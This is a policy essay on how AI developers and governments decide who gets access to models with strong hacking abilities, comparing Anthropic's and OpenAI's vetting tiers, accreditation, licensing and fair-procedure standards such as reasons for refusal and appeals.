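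If the official was right, Anthropic may have been following government policy in early September, although it didn't say so. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that same week, despite Astra's "critical" rating for hacking. This could still fit the official's account, because the US government may have tested Astra first. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a report that the administration had withdrawn the request.

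AISI wanted access to Mythos 5.1 to check it, and others use AISI's results, such as its findings on Fable 5's safeguards. Excluding AISI therefore also deprives American customers of an independent test of the model's safeguards. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that Washington alone would review the most advanced models.

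### Matching access to the model and the customer

In June 2025, researchers proposed a more systematic way to choose customers, which they called "differential access". The aim is to give defenders an advantage over attackers, so a developer has to think about whom to help as well as whom to keep out. The researchers describe three approaches:

- **Promote access.** The developer encourages defenders to use a low-risk model, for example by publishing its weights or offering financial incentives.
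- **Manage access.** The developer checks who customers are and gives more trusted ones more dangerous abilities.
- **Deny by default.** The developer admits only a few carefully chosen defenders. This is for models that could, for instance, give a small criminal group the hacking power of a state.

Project Glasswing was close to denial by default, while Anthropic's October tiers and OpenAI's Daybreak use managed access. Denying access to nearly everyone reduces misuse, but it can leave most defenders unprepared if attackers steal the model or build one like it.

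The choice of approach depends mainly on the model's capability. The researchers suggest a scale based on AISI's, which runs from no hacking skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. They would rate a model by its best score in any area, so one that writes exploits at the level of a state agency but analyses malware at the level of an apprentice would count as state-level.

The developer then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in open-source software, and compares the defenders who could help achieve it by their criticality (how much other people depend on them) and maturity (how safely and quickly they could use the model). The researchers would prioritise critical organisations, including those that need help to use a model at all. Skilled independent researchers would come next, because they can find flaws that affect many people.

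Hospitals are critical but often have few security staff, so a hospital given a model that writes exploits might struggle to use it well or to keep thieves out of the account. It would benefit more from a scanner that returns patches, or from a testing firm that does the work. Anthropic allows both, and tells organisations that rely on outside penetration testers to have the testing firm apply. A hospital with its own security team can apply for Defense Access if it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. Hospitals aren't among the sectors Anthropic named when it launched its infrastructure programme, although they have the same shortage of staff.

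A penetration-testing firm is usually less critical than a hospital, but it has more skill and protects many clients, so it should get access to exploit writing under managed access. Anthropic asks firms applying for Red Team Access for one proof of standing, such as recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw or accreditation from CREST, an industry body that assesses testing firms. A small firm with no such proof can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. It then needs separate approval to use Claude for clients. These conditions are sensible, but a new firm with two excellent testers and no credit for a catalogued flaw may have to wait a year.

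A foreign government agency is the hardest of the three to judge. It may run essential systems and have expert staff, but it may also want to break into other countries' networks. Differential access would prioritize an agency like ENISA and give a foreign intelligence service much less access. Anthropic accepts applications from government red teams and asks them for much the same evidence of skill and permission as a bank's red team. But it may also reject an applicant if a government might be able to compel access. Read literally, this covers every government agency, so Anthropic should say which governments it means.

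An agency's nationality matters most in Anthropic's highest tier, Specialized Access, because the US government helps review every application. A Dutch agency that wants to use Claude to test the Dutch power grid would therefore have to satisfy American officials as well as Anthropic. OpenAI has a separate application route for governments.

### Who else could decide?

The main alternatives to private choice differ in how quickly they would work and whom they would answer to.

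| Decider | Speed | Accountability | Who might capture it | Fairness across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Days or weeks once a scheme exists | Weak, mainly through customers and contracts | Its own sales staff and partners | Depends on its home government |
| Government licensing office | Probably slow | Strong if courts can review it | Politicians and large applicants | Poor if it favours its own citizens |
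| Independent accrediting body | Slow at first, then quick for accredited firms | Depends on its charter | The firms that pay its fees | Good if other countries recognise it |
| Industry-wide criteria | Fairly quick to agree | Weak | The largest developers | Good, unless every developer makes the same mistake |
| Legal duty to serve critical infrastructure | Quick for organisations already listed | Strong, through regulators and courts | Lobbyists who influence the list | Usually stops at the border |

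Government licensing can include protections. The US licenses laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, with FBI checks on staff and a right to appeal, and Adam Conner's proposals would give AI developers similar protections. But the US government's conduct in 2026 suggests that a licensing office might not stay independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked staff at CAISSI, an AI centre in the Commerce Department, to report to it informally, although the centre is supposed to be independent. A licensing office under similar pressure could favour companies that the president liked. US licensing might not have been fairer to ENISA or AISI, because US policy led to ENISA's exclusion and probably to AISI's.

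An accrediting body could vet a testing firm or researcher once and let them use the result with every developer. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from CREST and from CHECK, a British government scheme, as evidence. A common process might have helped a security researcher who applied to both Anthropic and OpenAI and described the experience in the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. According to the researcher, Anthropic granted approval instantly, but OpenAI's system repeatedly failed to grant it even after the identity check succeeded, though OpenAI approved a colleague from the same team.

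Accreditors have their own conflict of interest, because they usually earn fees from the firms they judge. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments whose issuers paid for the ratings. Developers could reduce this danger by helping to fund the accreditor and by checking how often accredited firms later misuse a model. They would still have to monitor those firms, because employees of an accredited firm could still misuse the model.

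Developers could also agree on criteria among themselves. Several companies that make DNA to order did this in 2009, when they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted common rules for screening orders and customers. AI developers could agree on how a tester should prove that a system's owner has given permission. But such rules don't bind companies outside the group, so an open-weight developer could ignore them. If members shared lists of rejected customers, one company's mistake could also shut a customer out everywhere. Competition law is stricter on such joint exclusion than on one firm's refusal.

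A legal duty to serve critical infrastructure would deal most directly with the imbalance in blame, because developers would face a penalty for wrongful refusals as well as blame for bad approvals. US telephone companies already have to restore service to enrolled organisations, such as hospitals and emergency services, before ordinary customers. A similar law could require AI developers to serve hospitals and power companies that meet basic security conditions. But many hospitals couldn't fix hundreds of new flaws by themselves, so the law would have to provide for help as well as access. An American law probably wouldn't protect a hospital in Portugal.

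These options could work together. An accreditor could vet testing firms, and a law could guarantee hospitals a scanner or a visit from experts. Developers would keep the power to suspend suspicious accounts, since they can do that fastest. A government body could hear appeals without having to approve every customer.

### What should any decider have to do?

Ramzanali and Rajan's draft bill already covers published policies and equal treatment. The Santa Clara Principles are a useful model for the rest of a fair procedure. Civil-society groups and academics wrote them in 2018 for social media companies that remove posts or suspend accounts. They call for notice with reasons, a real chance to appeal, and published figures on how often a company takes these actions.

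Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI meets all these standards for access to hacking abilities.

| Standard | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Mostly met | Partly met |
| Reasons for a refusal | Not promised | Not given for failed individual checks, according to support staff |
| Appeal | No stated appeal, but applicants may reapply after seven days | None for failed individual checks, according to support staff |
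| Equal treatment of rivals | No clear commitment | No clear commitment |
| Regular figures on approvals and refusals | None apparent | None apparent |

Anthropic does best on published criteria. It lists the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An applicant who asks for Red Team Access but so far qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while the review continues. Anthropic mentions appeals in its rules on identity checks, but not for applicants whose identity is clear and whose security work it judges insufficient.

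OpenAI's published criteria are clearer for individuals than for organisations. The company specifies the security settings individuals need, and gave existing users until 1 October to adopt them. According to an earlier OpenAI help page, organisations may have to describe their cyber skills and planned defensive work, and approval is "not automatic".

In the researcher's thread, OpenAI's support staff said that they couldn't override or explain a failed check and that the scheme didn't allow retries or appeals, even though the verification page showed a prompt to try again. OpenAI does sometimes give reasons when it removes access. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reports that OpenAI emailed them in July to say their access had ended because their account no longer had an eligible paid plan. The user bought one and reapplied, but the system neither approved nor clearly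 refused the request, and support couldn't change the result.

Developers may worry that explaining why they refused access will help attackers. If Anthropic told a thief that a test report looked forged, the thief could forge a better one. US lenders have a similar problem with fraud, but federal law still requires them to give people specific reasons for refusing credit. A developer could say which requirement the applicant hadn't met without explaining how it spots forgeries. If even that would reveal too much, an independent reviewer could check the decision against the full file.

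Such a reviewer would also be the best protection for competitors. A start-up that sells a code scanner sees only its own application, so it can't tell whether the developer approved a bank with weaker security. A reviewer could compare the two applications without revealing either company's secrets to the other.

The US government doesn't meet these standards either. It didn't explain its June letter and hasn't published its review framework. But it has started to ask more of developers. President Trump's AI task force said in October that they must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. A similar requirement for access decisions could cover the number of applications, refusals and successful appeals, along with waiting times by country and type of customer. Those figures would show whether hospitals or foreign defenders waited longer than a developer's partners.
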